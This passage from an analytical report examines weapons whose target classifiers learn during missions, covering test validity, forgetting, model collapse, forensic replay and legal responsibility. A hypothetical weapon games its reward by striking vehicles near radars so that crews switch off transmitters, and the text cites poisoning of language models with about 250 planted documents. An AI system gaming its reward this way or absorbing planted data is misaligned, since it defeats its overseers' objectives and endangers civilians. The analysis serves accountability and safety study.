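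There is little measured evidence of how much accuracy frozen models lose in combat. The experts who discussed the striped trucks said the paint may reduce detection, but Euromaidan Press reports no figure. Makarchuk says a steadily falling share of drones hit their targets. Jamming and better defences could cause that as easily as poor recognition. Ukraine's ministry reported in 2025, and again in August 2026, that its software detected about 70% of enemy equipment in drone video. Retraining may have only just kept pace with Russian countermeasures, or the ministry may have repeated an old figure. The clearest measurements come from laboratory tests such as Guha Majumdar and Saha's, but nobody in those tests was trying to deceive the classifier.

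The evidence that opponents adapt is strong, but it supports faster retraining at base more clearly than learning in flight. Ukraine already partly counters jamming without learning in flight. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch to the target, raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. If a classifier needs thousands of images to cope with new paint, a single drone is unlikely to see enough on one mission. A group of drones could pool their images, but they would need working links to one another. A drone that loses its link to base also loses human corrections, so it would have only its own labels to learn from.

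Learning on board makes the most sense for a reusable system on a long mission, when conditions change too suddenly to wait for the next update and the system receives reliable feedback. Even then, an enemy who knows that the weapon learns could try to influence what it learns. Feldman and colleagues themselves warn that a more adaptable classifier is more open to manipulation.

### Could better adaptation spare civilians?

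The humanitarian argument for faster learning is that a classifier that keeps up with changing conditions should make fewer mistakes, including fewer attacks on civilians. Whether adaptation protects civilians depends on which mistakes it corrects. If a drone overlooks a military truck because of new striped paint, the attacker loses a target but the error harms no civilians. Training the drone to accept striped trucks as targets might increase the danger to civilians if the model also became more likely to accept other vehicles with bold markings.

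Adaptation could protect civilians when their vehicles come to look more like military ones. If farmers started to put anti-drone cages on their tractors, a frozen model trained on caged military vehicles might mistake the tractors for targets. An updated model could learn the difference, provided somebody had labelled the tractors correctly. Engineers at a base could also update the model, so learning during the mission would add a benefit only until their update arrived.

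The available figures provide little evidence about how often these systems mistake civilians or civilian objects for targets. Ukraine's 70% detection rate measures the share of enemy targets found, not the share of civilian objects wrongly marked as targets. One company executive told the New York Times that his model had produced fewer than 5% false alarms during training, but the summaries do not explain what the percentage measures. If it means that the model wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles, and the model also finds 70% of military ones, then on a road with 200 civilian vehicles and ten military trucks it would flag ten civilian vehicles and seven trucks. Supporting the humanitarian argument would require comparing how often frozen and adapting versions of the same weapon wrongly select civilians under the same changing conditions. None of these ministries or companies offers such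 a comparison.

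## Why tests stop predicting a system that has changed

Suppose engineers show a frozen classifier 300 civilian vehicles, and it marks none of them as a target. It might still mark the next one. If it wrongly marked 1% of such vehicles, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without an error, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, and a higher error rate would make that even less likely. Statisticians therefore use the rule of thumb that after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. For 300 trials, the bound is 1%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the engineers would need 3,000 trials without a failure.

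The bound holds only under three conditions. The trials must be independent, so 300 frames of one lorry on one road count for little more than a single trial. The test vehicles must resemble those the weapon will meet. The classifier in the weapon must be the one the engineers tested, with the same parameters and attack threshold.

A system that learns in operation breaks the last condition with its first update, because nobody has tested the new version. Most updates are small, and most of the old results would probably still hold. But engineers can't tell from the 300 trials which ones, and even a small change can reverse the decision on an object close to the threshold. They would need to run 300 new trials every hour to have the same assurance about each version of a drone that updated hourly.

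Testers could instead test the learning process as a whole. They would simulate 300 missions with the learning switched on and count those in which the system wrongly selected a civilian vehicle. If there were none, the upper bound on the rate of such missions would be 1%. This test is valid and probably the best available for such a system, but it requires a lot of simulation. Engagements within a mission share a history, so they are not independent, and a whole mission counts as only one trial. The simulated missions must also resemble real ones in both the kinds of object and the order of events, and the enemy partly determines that order.

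Some learning methods come with mathematical guarantees, but these concern averages over time. For sufficiently well-behaved problems, theorists can prove statements of the form

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The left side is the learner's average loss over $T$ decisions. The first term on the right is the average loss of the best single fixed model, chosen with hindsight, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem. Suppose each error adds 1 to the total loss and $C$ is 1. Over 10,000 decisions, the learner may make up to 100 more errors than the best fixed model, or 1% of decisions. All 100 could happen at one crossroads on one afternoon, and the bound would still hold. Over 25 decisions, the bound allows five extra errors, or 20%. The best fixed model may be poor, and the loss measures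 disagreement with the feedback signal, which may be wrong. A commander has to judge particular attacks, and a bound on the average does not limit the risk in any one of them.

### Three lorries

An invented weapon with a single adjustable number is enough to show how test results go out of date. It gives every object a heat score, and anything above a threshold counts as a target. The threshold is the midpoint between the average score of civilian objects, which stays at 6, and the average score of targets, which starts at 10. The threshold therefore starts at 8. The weapon labels its own data. Whenever it accepts an object as a target, it adjusts the target average:

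$$\text{new average} = 0.8 \times \text{old average} + 0.2 \times \text{score}$$

Two identical copies, A and B, meet the same three civilian lorries in opposite orders.

| | A: score | A: threshold | A: result | B: score | B: threshold | B: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lorry | 8.2 | 8.00 | Accepted | 7.7 | 8.00 | Rejected |
| Second lorry | 7.9 | 7.82 | Accepted | 7.9 | 8.00 | Rejected |
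| Third lorry | 7.7 | 7.65 | Accepted | 8.2 | 8.00 | Accepted |
| Afterwards | | 7.49 | | | 7.82 | |

A frozen version would also have accepted the hottest lorry, but only that one, whatever order the lorries appeared in. In weapon A, the first mistake lowered the threshold enough for it to accept the second lorry, and the second mistake lowered it enough to accept the third. Of the six possible orders, one leads to three wrong attacks, two lead to two wrong attacks each, and the other three lead to one each.

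In principle, the threshold could fall almost to 6, the score of an average civilian object. If every accepted object scored only just above the threshold, the gap between the threshold and that average would shrink by a tenth each time, and seven acceptances would bring the threshold below 7. Real targets raise it again, but slowly. After accepting the three lorries, weapon A would have to meet eight real targets scoring 10 before it would again reject a lorry that scored 7.9.

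A fourth lorry, scoring 7.6, is now a target for A but not for B, although both weapons left the factory with the same software and have encountered the same three vehicles.

Suppose the 300 civilian vehicles in the original test all scored below 8, and 30 of them scored between 7.5 and 7.95. The weapon rejected all 300 and passed. If engineers switched off the learning in weapon A and repeated the test, the weapon would accept those 30, an error rate of 10% on the same vehicles. To predict this result, the engineers would have needed to know which lorries would come down the road, and in what order.

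### How much order matters in real models

Real models have far more adjustable numbers, and the effect of order varies a good deal between methods. Sacilotti, dos Santos and Almeida (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts*, tested models that recognise human actions in video clips. They showed each model the same clips in four orders. In one, the actions were mixed at random, and in another, all the clips of one action came before any of the next. A frozen model scored 89.5% in every order because it does not change during use. BATCLIP, an existing method that adapts the same kind of model during use, scored between 82.0% and 88.8%.

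In a second test, which reversed the roles of the two video collections, the order of the clips determined whether learning improved the score. The frozen model scored 82.8%. BATCLIP scored 85.3% when the clips arrived in random order but 82.2% when each batch contained only one action. A developer who had tested only with random batches would have concluded that adapting was better.

Sacilotti and colleagues' own learner, whose updates keep it close to two frozen reference models, beat the frozen model in every order in both tests. Even so, its advantage in the second test ranged from 0.4 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the order.

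Other experiments found much smaller effects of order. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) used a set of difficult photographs to compare four methods that accumulate evidence from one image to the next. No method's accuracy changed by more than about 1.4 points, whether the easier images came first, last or at random. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average fluctuation of less than 0.15% over three random shuffles. Designers can therefore reduce order dependence.

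But random shuffling is a mild test because it keeps the mix of images roughly the same throughout, whereas a drone may see only farm vehicles in the morning and a military column in the afternoon. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual decisions change. Two versions of a classifier that each get 90 out of 100 images right may disagree on as many as 20 of them, so whether a person's vehicle is classified as a target can depend on which version is running.

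### Losing earlier skills

When a model learns something new, it can lose the ability to do something it did well before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes, and an update changes them only to reduce the loss on the current data. Unless the designers add a way to protect earlier skills, the update rule does not penalise forgetting them. Suppose a drone spends three weeks over a sector with many radars under netting and no ambulances. The updates that improve its recognition of netting may alter weights that it needs to tell an ambulance from a command vehicle, and with no ambulances in the new data, there is no error signal to correct the change.

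Amar and Lindenbaum measured how much a self-labelling classifier forgets. Their model started with an error rate of about 17.3% on ordinary photographs of 100 kinds of object. After it adapted to a stream of degraded photographs, they tested it on the ordinary ones again. They varied how quickly the teacher copy of the model followed the student. At the faster end of the range, the error on ordinary photographs rose to between 25% and 27%. At the slowest setting it fell to 15.9%, a slight improvement on the old task. The difference came from a single setting, a number between 0.999 and 0.9999. These runs also included the researchers' own method for stabilising the labels, which did not prevent forgetting by itself.

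It is hard to predict which skill will suffer. *Class Incremental Learning for Algorithm Selection* (2025) describes classifiers that learned two categories and then two more. In five of the six sequences, one of the two categories did worse when its data came second, although one would expect the final model to do better on whatever it learned last. In the worst case, the category's accuracy was 14% lower.

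Performance can also fall when conditions return to normal. In Rimawi's experiments with an industrial robot that learned to classify objects, performance fell when a disturbance began and could fall again when it ended. A robot that has adjusted to a dark workshop has to readjust when the lights come on. Repeated disturbances led to catastrophic forgetting, although the recovery policies he added kept performance steady.

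Checking that an updated weapon recognises the new camouflage would not reveal whether it has become worse at recognising other things. To find such losses, the engineers would have to repeat the whole original test, including objects unrelated to the update. Goodman and colleagues explain that the US Navy prototype for tracking movement on carrier decks stores a set of test images so that it can check for lost abilities while in use. It can find only the losses that those images cover.

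### Errors that accumulate

In the lorry example, one wrong label made the next more likely. Errors in self-labelling image classifiers can compound in the same way until the classifiers assign nearly everything to a few categories, which researchers call collapse. Amar and Lindenbaum counted a run as collapsed if the model afterwards misclassified more than 95% of ordinary photographs.

As a safeguard, the EATA method updates only on images for which its predictions seem reliable and which differ enough from earlier ones. In tests on a stream of images whose mix of categories was uneven and kept changing, EATA collapsed in four of eight runs with a high learning rate and in none of three with a rate 60 times lower.

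A method that collapses half the time is in some ways worse for whoever has to approve a system than one that always collapses, because a single trial run has an even chance of missing the problem and three runs would all miss it one time in eight. The three successful runs at the lower rate are also weak evidence, since a method that collapsed in 60% of runs would still complete three in a row without collapsing about 6% of the time. The lower rate is very probably safer, because there is a clear reason to expect it, but three runs are too few to measure how much safer.

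The length of a test matters as much as the number of runs. In another of their experiments, the same 50 of 1,000 categories dominated a stream of about 446,000 images, which EATA went through in five passes. Its average error rose from 58.1% in the first pass to 78.6% in the fifth. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that a common precaution, letting the teacher follow the student slowly, works for streams of the usual length but does not stop errors from building up over longer ones. The paper proposes a teacher that never changes, which often prevented collapse but sometimes made the model adapt more slowly. It also recommends testing on streams of different lengths.

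The problem also affects question-answering models. *CTTA-T* (2025) compared such models and found that accumulated errors degraded the performance of all the existing methods on difficult tasks. The paper's own method remained stable or declined only slightly.

A model's confidence scores can stay high after it collapses, so an operator watching them may not notice the collapse. In one of Amar and Lindenbaum's fast settings, where two of three runs collapsed, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points. Since the model was wrong most of the time, nearly all of that gap must have been overconfidence.

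They remedied this by keeping the recent labels balanced across the categories, so that a few categories could not take over. None of the eight fast EATA runs collapsed with this addition, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell to 7 points. But it slightly increased the error of a slow learner that had been stable without it, from 47.5% to 49.1%. A weapon's designers would have to judge beforehand whether its learning was likely to become unstable, which depends on what the weapon will encounter.

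### Faulty rewards

Some systems fail because they optimise the objective their designers set. For example, some test-time adaptation methods adjust a model to reduce the entropy of its predictions, because confident predictions are usually more accurate. But a model that labels every image the same way with complete confidence has zero entropy, the best possible score, and is almost always wrong.

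Amar and Lindenbaum's tests of TENT, the entropy-reducing method, came close to this. At its best learning rate, TENT misclassified 67.5% of badly degraded images and 32.9% of ordinary ones. At the highest rate they tried, all three runs collapsed, with errors of 95.9% and 99.6%. No sensible engineer would choose that rate, which was 600 times the best one, but the result matters because nothing in TENT's objective prevents such a collapse.

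A faulty reward can pass a test before deployment because the system has not yet discovered how to exploit it. The earlier example of a weapon that receives a reward whenever a radar signal stops can show this with invented figures. At first the weapon attacks radars directly. It destroys the radar in 60% of its strikes, and the signal stops only in those strikes, so the reward matches the true rate of success during testing. During use, the weapon tries attacking other vehicles near the radar. The crew then switches off the transmitter in 80% of cases, while the strike destroys the radar in only 5%. The learning rule favours the action with the higher average reward, so the weapon changes its tactics. The share of strikes that earn a reward rises from 60% to 80%, while the share that destroy the radar falls from 60% to 5%.

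More trials before deployment would not have helped if they covered only the original behaviour. Monitoring the reward during use would make things worse, because a steadily rising reward would look like improvement. Somebody would have to inspect what the weapon actually hit to detect the change, and people often lack that information in combat.

### Hostile data

Most published research on misleading a learning system with planted data concerns civilian systems, and the results point in different directions.

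*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers mixed malicious documents into the training text of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to compromise models of every size to a similar degree. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the effect. The researchers saw the same pattern when they gave models further training. These were text models that were not learning in operation, so we cannot use the figure of 250 to estimate how many objects it would take to mislead a drone.

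Evidence on classifiers that adapt during use is more reassuring. According to Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, hostile images can make such a classifier less accurate on other people's images, but they argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger. Some of those studies assumed that the attacker could read the model's current parameters, see other users' images, or supply all the hostile data before adaptation began. In their benchmarks, adaptive methods withstood existing attacks better than earlier work had suggested, though an attack they designed for more realistic conditions was more effective than previous ones. Some ordinary precautions, such as ignoring uncertain predictions and averaging updates slowly, seemed to help.

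The conditions that Su and colleagues treat as realistic are those of an online service, where an attacker supplies only part of the data. An attack could be easier in war, because an enemy controls the appearance of his own vehicles, and where there is little civilian traffic these may be most of what the weapon's sensors record. But Su and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the model's original parameters, which an army would try to keep secret, and this could make an attack harder.

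The $3/n$ bound is also less reliable when data are hostile, because it assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the weapon will encounter, and an opponent will look for cases missing from the sample. Frozen models are vulnerable to such cases too, as the striped Russian trucks suggest, but deceiving a frozen model does not change how it classifies later vehicles.

### What freezing preserves when the world changes

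Supporters of adaptive systems can reply that freezing a model does not make it predictable, because the world changes and the model fails in ways that its old test results did not indicate. They are right about accuracy. In a very simple demonstration from 2023, Goodman and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits tilted by up to 10 degrees. It recognised every digit tilted by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those tilted by 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining during use helped when the tilt increased slowly, but made little difference when it changed quickly.

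Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, made a much larger comparison using long streams of photographs in which one kind of damage, such as blur, gradually gave way to another. They tested three levels of difficulty, with nine variants of each. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by a frozen model and by several versions that learned during use.

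| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
| ETA | 45.1 | 33.7 | 1.2 |
| CMF | 61.5 | 51.5 | 1.8 |
| REM | 66.2 | 58.0 | 11.0 |
| C-MAE | 51.2 | 43.5 | 26.9 |
| ROID | 60.9 | 52.2 | 14.3 |
| ROID with partial resets | 61.5 | 53.6 | 28.1 |

The frozen model lost almost three quarters of its accuracy between the easy and the hard streams, a loss nobody could have calculated from the easy results alone. The learning models' results were even harder to extrapolate. REM was the best on the easy and medium streams but fell below the frozen model on the hard ones, where its accuracy also varied widely between variants. C-MAE did worse than the frozen model on the easy streams and much better on the hard ones. The version of ROID that reset some of its layers to their original state whenever a collapse seemed likely beat the frozen model at every level, so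 limits on change can give a learning model much of the stability it otherwise lacks.

Learning helped more with an older type of network. On the hard streams, the frozen version scored 1.3% and ROID scored 12.5%, both too low to be useful in a weapon.

Lim and colleagues also ran models through the same four kinds of image 20 times in a row. The frozen model scored 32.5% on both the first and the twentieth round, while ETA dropped from 41.2% to 34.2%. On a different set of images, ETA improved from 30.6% to 35.8%, while the frozen model stayed at 3.1%. ETA was still more accurate than the frozen model at the end in both cases, so someone who cared only about average accuracy would choose it. But there was no good way to find out in advance how it would perform on the twentieth round, short of running all 20.

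What freezing preserves, then, is the function: the same input produces the same output on any day and in every copy of the weapon. This allows engineers to add up evidence. Suppose they find that a frozen classifier makes errors on 2% of vehicles on dry ground and on 20% of vehicles in snow. If a quarter of the vehicles on a mission will be in snow, they can expect an overall error rate of

$$0.75 \times 2\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 6.5\%$$

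and the order in which the weapon meets the snow makes no difference. With a learning classifier, the 2% might no longer hold after an hour in the snow. Each new test of a frozen model adds to what people know about it, while for a learner the results also depend on everything it has encountered up to that point.

Engineers can also test a frozen model while the weapons that use it are in the field. If the enemy repaints its trucks, engineers can run an identical copy of the model on pictures of the new paint to learn how the weapons now behave. For weapons that learn, engineers would first have to obtain the current model from each weapon, which they cannot do while jamming cuts the link.

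A frozen weapon can still lose accuracy when conditions change, and its old test results do not apply to conditions that nobody tested. Freezing also gives no warning when those conditions arrive. A commander who knows that the error rate in snow is 20% can avoid using the weapon in snow. But if civilian tractors start carrying a new kind of cage and nobody at the base has heard about it, the commander will rely on the old 2% figure, and the frozen weapon will make the same mistake with every tractor that has one.

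## Reconstructing why a target was engaged, and who answers for it

After a weapon hits a farmer's tractor, an investigator has to find out which version of the software selected the tractor and why that version treated it as a target. Even with a full record, the investigator may be able to identify the version but not the reason for its selection.

### What an investigator needs

For a rule-based weapon, such as a munition that attacks listed radar signals, the investigator needs the code, the list and mission parameters that people loaded before launch, and the sensor log. If the munition hit a civilian transmitter, the log gives the signal's frequency and pulse rate, and the list contains the matching entry. These records establish which version of the code ran and why it selected the transmitter. Someone may still have to explain how that entry got onto the list.

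For a frozen model, the investigator also needs the model version and the score above which the drone attacks. With a register of what the army loaded into each drone, the investigator can run the recorded image through an identical copy. If the copy gives the tractor the same score as the drone did, the investigator knows which version acted, but not why the score was so high.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented cleaning robot that runs into a pushchair parked in front of a banner with similar colours. An expert with the robot's logs could show that the pushchair was missing from its list of obstacles, and could rule out jamming if the raw sensor data looked normal. But the pushchair might have blended into the banner, or vandals might have put stickers on the banner to deceive the software. A recent update might also have raised the confidence the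 robot needed to treat something as an obstacle, which the expert could check by running the older version on the same image. If a single network turned sensor data directly into motor commands, there might be no list of obstacles to inspect.

They say that the expert would need data from the last few minutes before and after the accident. That may be enough for a frozen model, but a learning system may have learned the relevant behaviour hours earlier. The expert then needs the original model, all later updates in the order they were made, and the data and feedback behind each update. The order matters because applying the same updates in a different order can change the result.

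| | Rule-based | Frozen | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To establish which version acted | Code, target list and settings | The same, plus the model file | The same, plus all updates before the strike or a copy saved at that moment |
| To reproduce its output | Sensor log | Sensor log | Sensor log |
| To investigate why | The rule that matched | Training data and tests of the model | Training data, tests, and everything the system learned from during use |

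### Saving versions and replaying updates

Suppose a drone carries a model with 25 million parameters, each of which takes up 4 bytes. One copy of the model then takes up 100 MB. If the drone updates the model ten times a second for 20 minutes and saves every version, it accumulates

$$10 \times 1{,}200 = 12{,}000 \text{ versions}, \qquad 12{,}000 \times 100\text{ MB} = 1.2\text{ TB}$$

A small drive can hold that much, but the drone would have to write a gigabyte every second, and it could hardly send data to its base at that rate.

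The total is much smaller if the drone can change only part of the model. If each update affects 0.1% of the parameters, the drone can save just those, and the record shrinks to 1.2 GB. If it adjusts only its attack threshold, the record takes up 48 kB. Designers who want a weapon's behaviour to be traceable therefore have a reason to limit how much of the model can change.

The drone could instead save the original model and log what went into each update, so that investigators can repeat the updates on the ground. The log would need the exact images, the feedback and the random seed, which is the number from which software generates its apparently random choices. At 1 MB per image, 12,000 images would take up 12 GB, a hundredth of the space needed for every version. Saving a full copy of the model once a minute would add about 2 GB and limit any replay to 600 updates. The drone could also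 record a 32-byte fingerprint of each version, calculated from its parameters. A replayed version with the same fingerprint is almost certainly the right one.

Replay works only if the computation gives the same result each time, and on different hardware it may not. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. The chips that run neural networks add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between chips, between software versions and sometimes between runs. In a frozen model this rarely matters. But suppose a self-labelling model with a threshold of 50% scored an object at 50.0001% in the air and scores it at 49.9999% in the laboratory. The replay will assign the opposite label, and all later updates will start from a different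 model. Engineers can largely prevent this by using the same hardware and fixing the order of operations, but this usually slows the computation, and they have to plan for it before the drone flies.

Missing records also do more damage when a drone learns in operation. If ten seconds are missing from its log, investigators cannot examine those ten seconds, as with a drone that doesn't learn, but they also cannot reliably reconstruct any later version of the model until the next full copy. Compressed video causes a similar problem if the drone learned from the uncompressed images, because the replay trains the model on slightly different data. When drones share updates, the log must also record when each update arrived.

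A munition that destroys itself on impact usually destroys its log as well. If its model was frozen, the army loses only the final sensor data, because it still has a register of which version was on board. If the model learned on the way to the target, the army loses that version too. The drone in the example could try to transmit its images during the flight, but this would need a fast link, at 10 MB per second, and jamming could cut it. Sending the fingerprints would take only 320 bytes per second, but investigators could use them only to check a version of the model that they had rebuilt from other records.

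A reusable drone could save a full copy of its model each time it attacked. The copies from five attacks would take up 500 MB and establish which version was in use each time, but they would not explain how the model had come to select those targets.

### Tracing an output back to the data

If investigators can recover every version, they can run the image of the tractor through all of them and find the update after which the model treated it as a target. They can then ask which data caused the change. Methods of data attribution estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The most direct method is to remove one example, train the model again and compare the results. Because this takes too long for large models, many methods use a shortcut:

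$$\text{contribution of update } t \;\approx\; \Delta\theta_t \cdot \nabla_\theta z(x)$$

Here $\Delta\theta_t$ is the change that update $t$ made to the parameters. The gradient $\nabla_\theta z(x)$ describes how a small change in each parameter would affect $z$, the model's raw score for the image $x$ before conversion to a percentage. An update that moved the parameters in a direction that raises $z$ makes a large contribution.

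The toy classifier that learned to associate netting with radars shows how hard the results can be to interpret. After it learned from eleven correctly labelled images of radar vehicles under netting, its score for a market stall had risen from 31% to 51%, just above the 50% threshold. The formula assigns 15% of the rise in the raw score to the first image and 6% to the last, although all eleven were identical. The first counted for more because the model was less certain then and made a larger correction.

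The direct method gives a different answer. Removing any one of the eleven images would have left the stall's score at 49.8%, so each image was decisive. With twelve images of such vehicles, the score would have reached 52%, and removing any one would have left it at 51%. By the direct method, no single image would then have been decisive, even though together they had turned the stall into a target.

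Something similar probably happens in large models. In the 2025 experiments, about 250 planted documents compromised language models. Removing one of them would presumably have made little difference, so investigators would have to suspect the whole group before they could test the effect of removing it.

Self-labelling can also make the shortcut badly wrong. In the earlier three-lorry example, weapon A wrongly accepted all three, and its threshold fell from 8.00 to 7.49. If investigators remove the first lorry but keep the labels that the weapon gave the other two, the threshold ends at 7.60, so the first lorry appears to have made little difference. If they let the weapon label the other two again, it rejects both and the threshold stays at 8.00. Investigators therefore have to rerun the whole sequence to find out how much depended on the first lorry.

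Attribution can show investigators which images to examine, and they may find that someone mislabelled them or that the enemy planted them. It does not show which features of those images the model used, but investigators can test this by altering the image of the target. If they remove the netting from the image of the stall, its score falls from 51% to 35%, which is good evidence that the netting made the difference. But every label in that example was correct, so knowing why the classifier selected the stall does not identify anyone who made a mistake.

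### The responsibility gap

Boulanin and Bo (2023) point out in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* that states have agreed that machines cannot be accountable for violations of the law of war. It is less clear how to hold people accountable in practice. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that this question had not featured strongly in the policy debate by 2022.

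Learning in operation makes it harder to assign responsibility because the maker can say that the product acquired the behaviour after delivery, and the user can say that nobody warned them it might. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect that injured people in civil cases would find it very difficult to prove that a learning product was already defective when it left its maker.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine changes its own rules during use, it may be unfair to hold either its maker or its operator responsible for what it does. In his view, it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, and an operating manual normally passes that control from the maker to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine does what the manual describes, and the maker is responsible if it does something else.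 But nobody can write a manual that describes what a machine will do if it changes its own rules.

Matthias imagines a Mars rover that takes pictures of the ground it crosses, stores them with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sensible algorithm that worked as intended. The rover's choice depended on what it had recorded on Mars. He concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to be fairly held responsible for them. Better engineering cannot remove the problem entirely, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

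Matthias also assumes that society cannot do without learning machines, because fixed programs cannot cope with tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. This assumption is less convincing for weapons, because an army can retrain a frozen model at its base, as Ukrainian companies do. If it uses a weapon that learns in flight instead, somebody has chosen to give up some control and can be asked to justify doing so. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer of adaptive lifts might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning, even if it is not responsible for a particular delay.

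In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. He argues that no one could fairly be held responsible. The programmers could not predict what the system would learn, and they may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander did not control the machine's choice, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, partly because relatives are entitled to know who killed a person and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

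The aircraft in Sparrow's argument has something like beliefs and desires of its own. Sparrow concedes that a weapon that is merely hard to predict may be similar enough to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts that some shells may miss and is responsible if they do. A classifier that adjusts its parameters is much closer to artillery than to Sparrow's aircraft. But gunners know from experience how widely their shells scatter, and the scatter does not depend on what earlier shells hit. An officer who launches a learning weapon may not know how large a risk he is accepting. The comparison with artillery holds only if tests of the whole learning process give a reasonable estimate of that risk.

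### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

A commander may be unable to foresee what a weapon will learn, but he can still decide not to launch it. The ICRC expects commanders to judge every possible strike when they activate a weapon, and says that they remain accountable for that judgement. It compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to firing blind. Not knowing whom he would hit is no defence for someone who fires blindly into a town.

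*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument from negligence law, under which a defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but need not have been able to foresee exactly how it would happen. People who know that a system may behave unpredictably cannot use its unpredictability as an excuse. The paper cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also notes that European product liability law takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker might therefore find it harder to argue that a fault arose only later.

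This reasoning works best for compensation and military discipline. It is much harder to use in a war crimes trial, because the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. A commander's carelessness about what a weapon might learn would usually not meet that standard.

The commander's responsibility also depends on what others told him. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) treats reasonable foresight as one of the basic conditions for blame. If developers assured a commander that a weapon could not extend its target profile to tractors, and he had no reason to doubt them, most of the blame belongs to the developers or to whoever accepted their evidence.

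Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Officers would study a system's decisions in simulations slow enough for people to follow, then authorise particular actions in advance. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the officers had authorised. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this. With a learning weapon, the officers would be authorising a version they had not studied, unless the directive also limited what the weapon could learn.

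Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. This would partly answer Sparrow's concern about unfair blame, because the person would have agreed to take the blame. The victims' relatives would know whom to hold responsible, but would not necessarily learn why the weapon attacked. A court could not convict a minister of a war crime simply because he had accepted this responsibility.

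### Command responsibility and state responsibility

Under the principle of command responsibility, military commanders can also answer for war crimes they did not order, if they failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent their subordinates from committing them (*Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, Oxford Political Review, 2026). The principle does not directly cover a case in which only the software went wrong, because a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. It could apply if a unit committed a crime by continuing to launch drones that it knew were attacking tractors, and its commander knew but did not intervene. Logs could be important evidence of what the unit and its commander knew at the time.

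Oxford Political Review argues that autonomous weapons divide decisions among developers, operators and the machine, so no single actor can definitively be responsible. But several people can each be responsible for their own part in a decision. The developer may have chosen an unstable learning method, the approving officer may have ignored failed tests, and the operator may have launched the weapon over a busy road. It may be hard to prove how much each contributed, especially without a record of the weapon's updates.

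State responsibility avoids much of this difficulty because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even if no court can convict an individual. Pacholska (2022), in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, accepts that some military AI may complicate individual responsibility but argues that it raises no unique problems for state responsibility. Individual and state responsibility can apply at the same time and complement each other, according to Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. States may also be responsible for failing to ensure, during development or acquisition, that a system complies with international law, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication*, a summary of Boutin's article. Buying a weapon without checking what it could learn could be such a failure.

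Holding a state responsible does not punish the people who made the decisions, and victims often have no direct way to claim compensation from a foreign state. Whoever brings a claim must also show that the state broke the law. A strike that kills civilians is not automatically unlawful, so the outcome may depend on what the weapon had learned by then, what the army knew about it and what precautions were feasible. The army usually holds any surviving records of this and may refuse to release them.

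Civil lawyers have faced a similar problem with companies that control the evidence about their own products. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe proposals to reverse the burden of proof, so that the company must show it was not at fault. Under a comparable rule for weapons, a state that let a munition learn in flight without preserving a recoverable record would have to show that the strike was lawful, and could not defeat the claim by citing the missing record.

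## How operators lose their understanding of a changing system

An operator may have only seconds to decide whether to let a weapon attack. He does not have the weeks that investigators can take after an attack to work out what the weapon had learned, so he must rely on what he knows of its past behaviour. Psychologists call such working knowledge a mental model. An operator can have a good one without understanding neural networks. It may be enough to know that the classifier does well on open ground, does badly in snow and sometimes mistakes a field kitchen for a radar.

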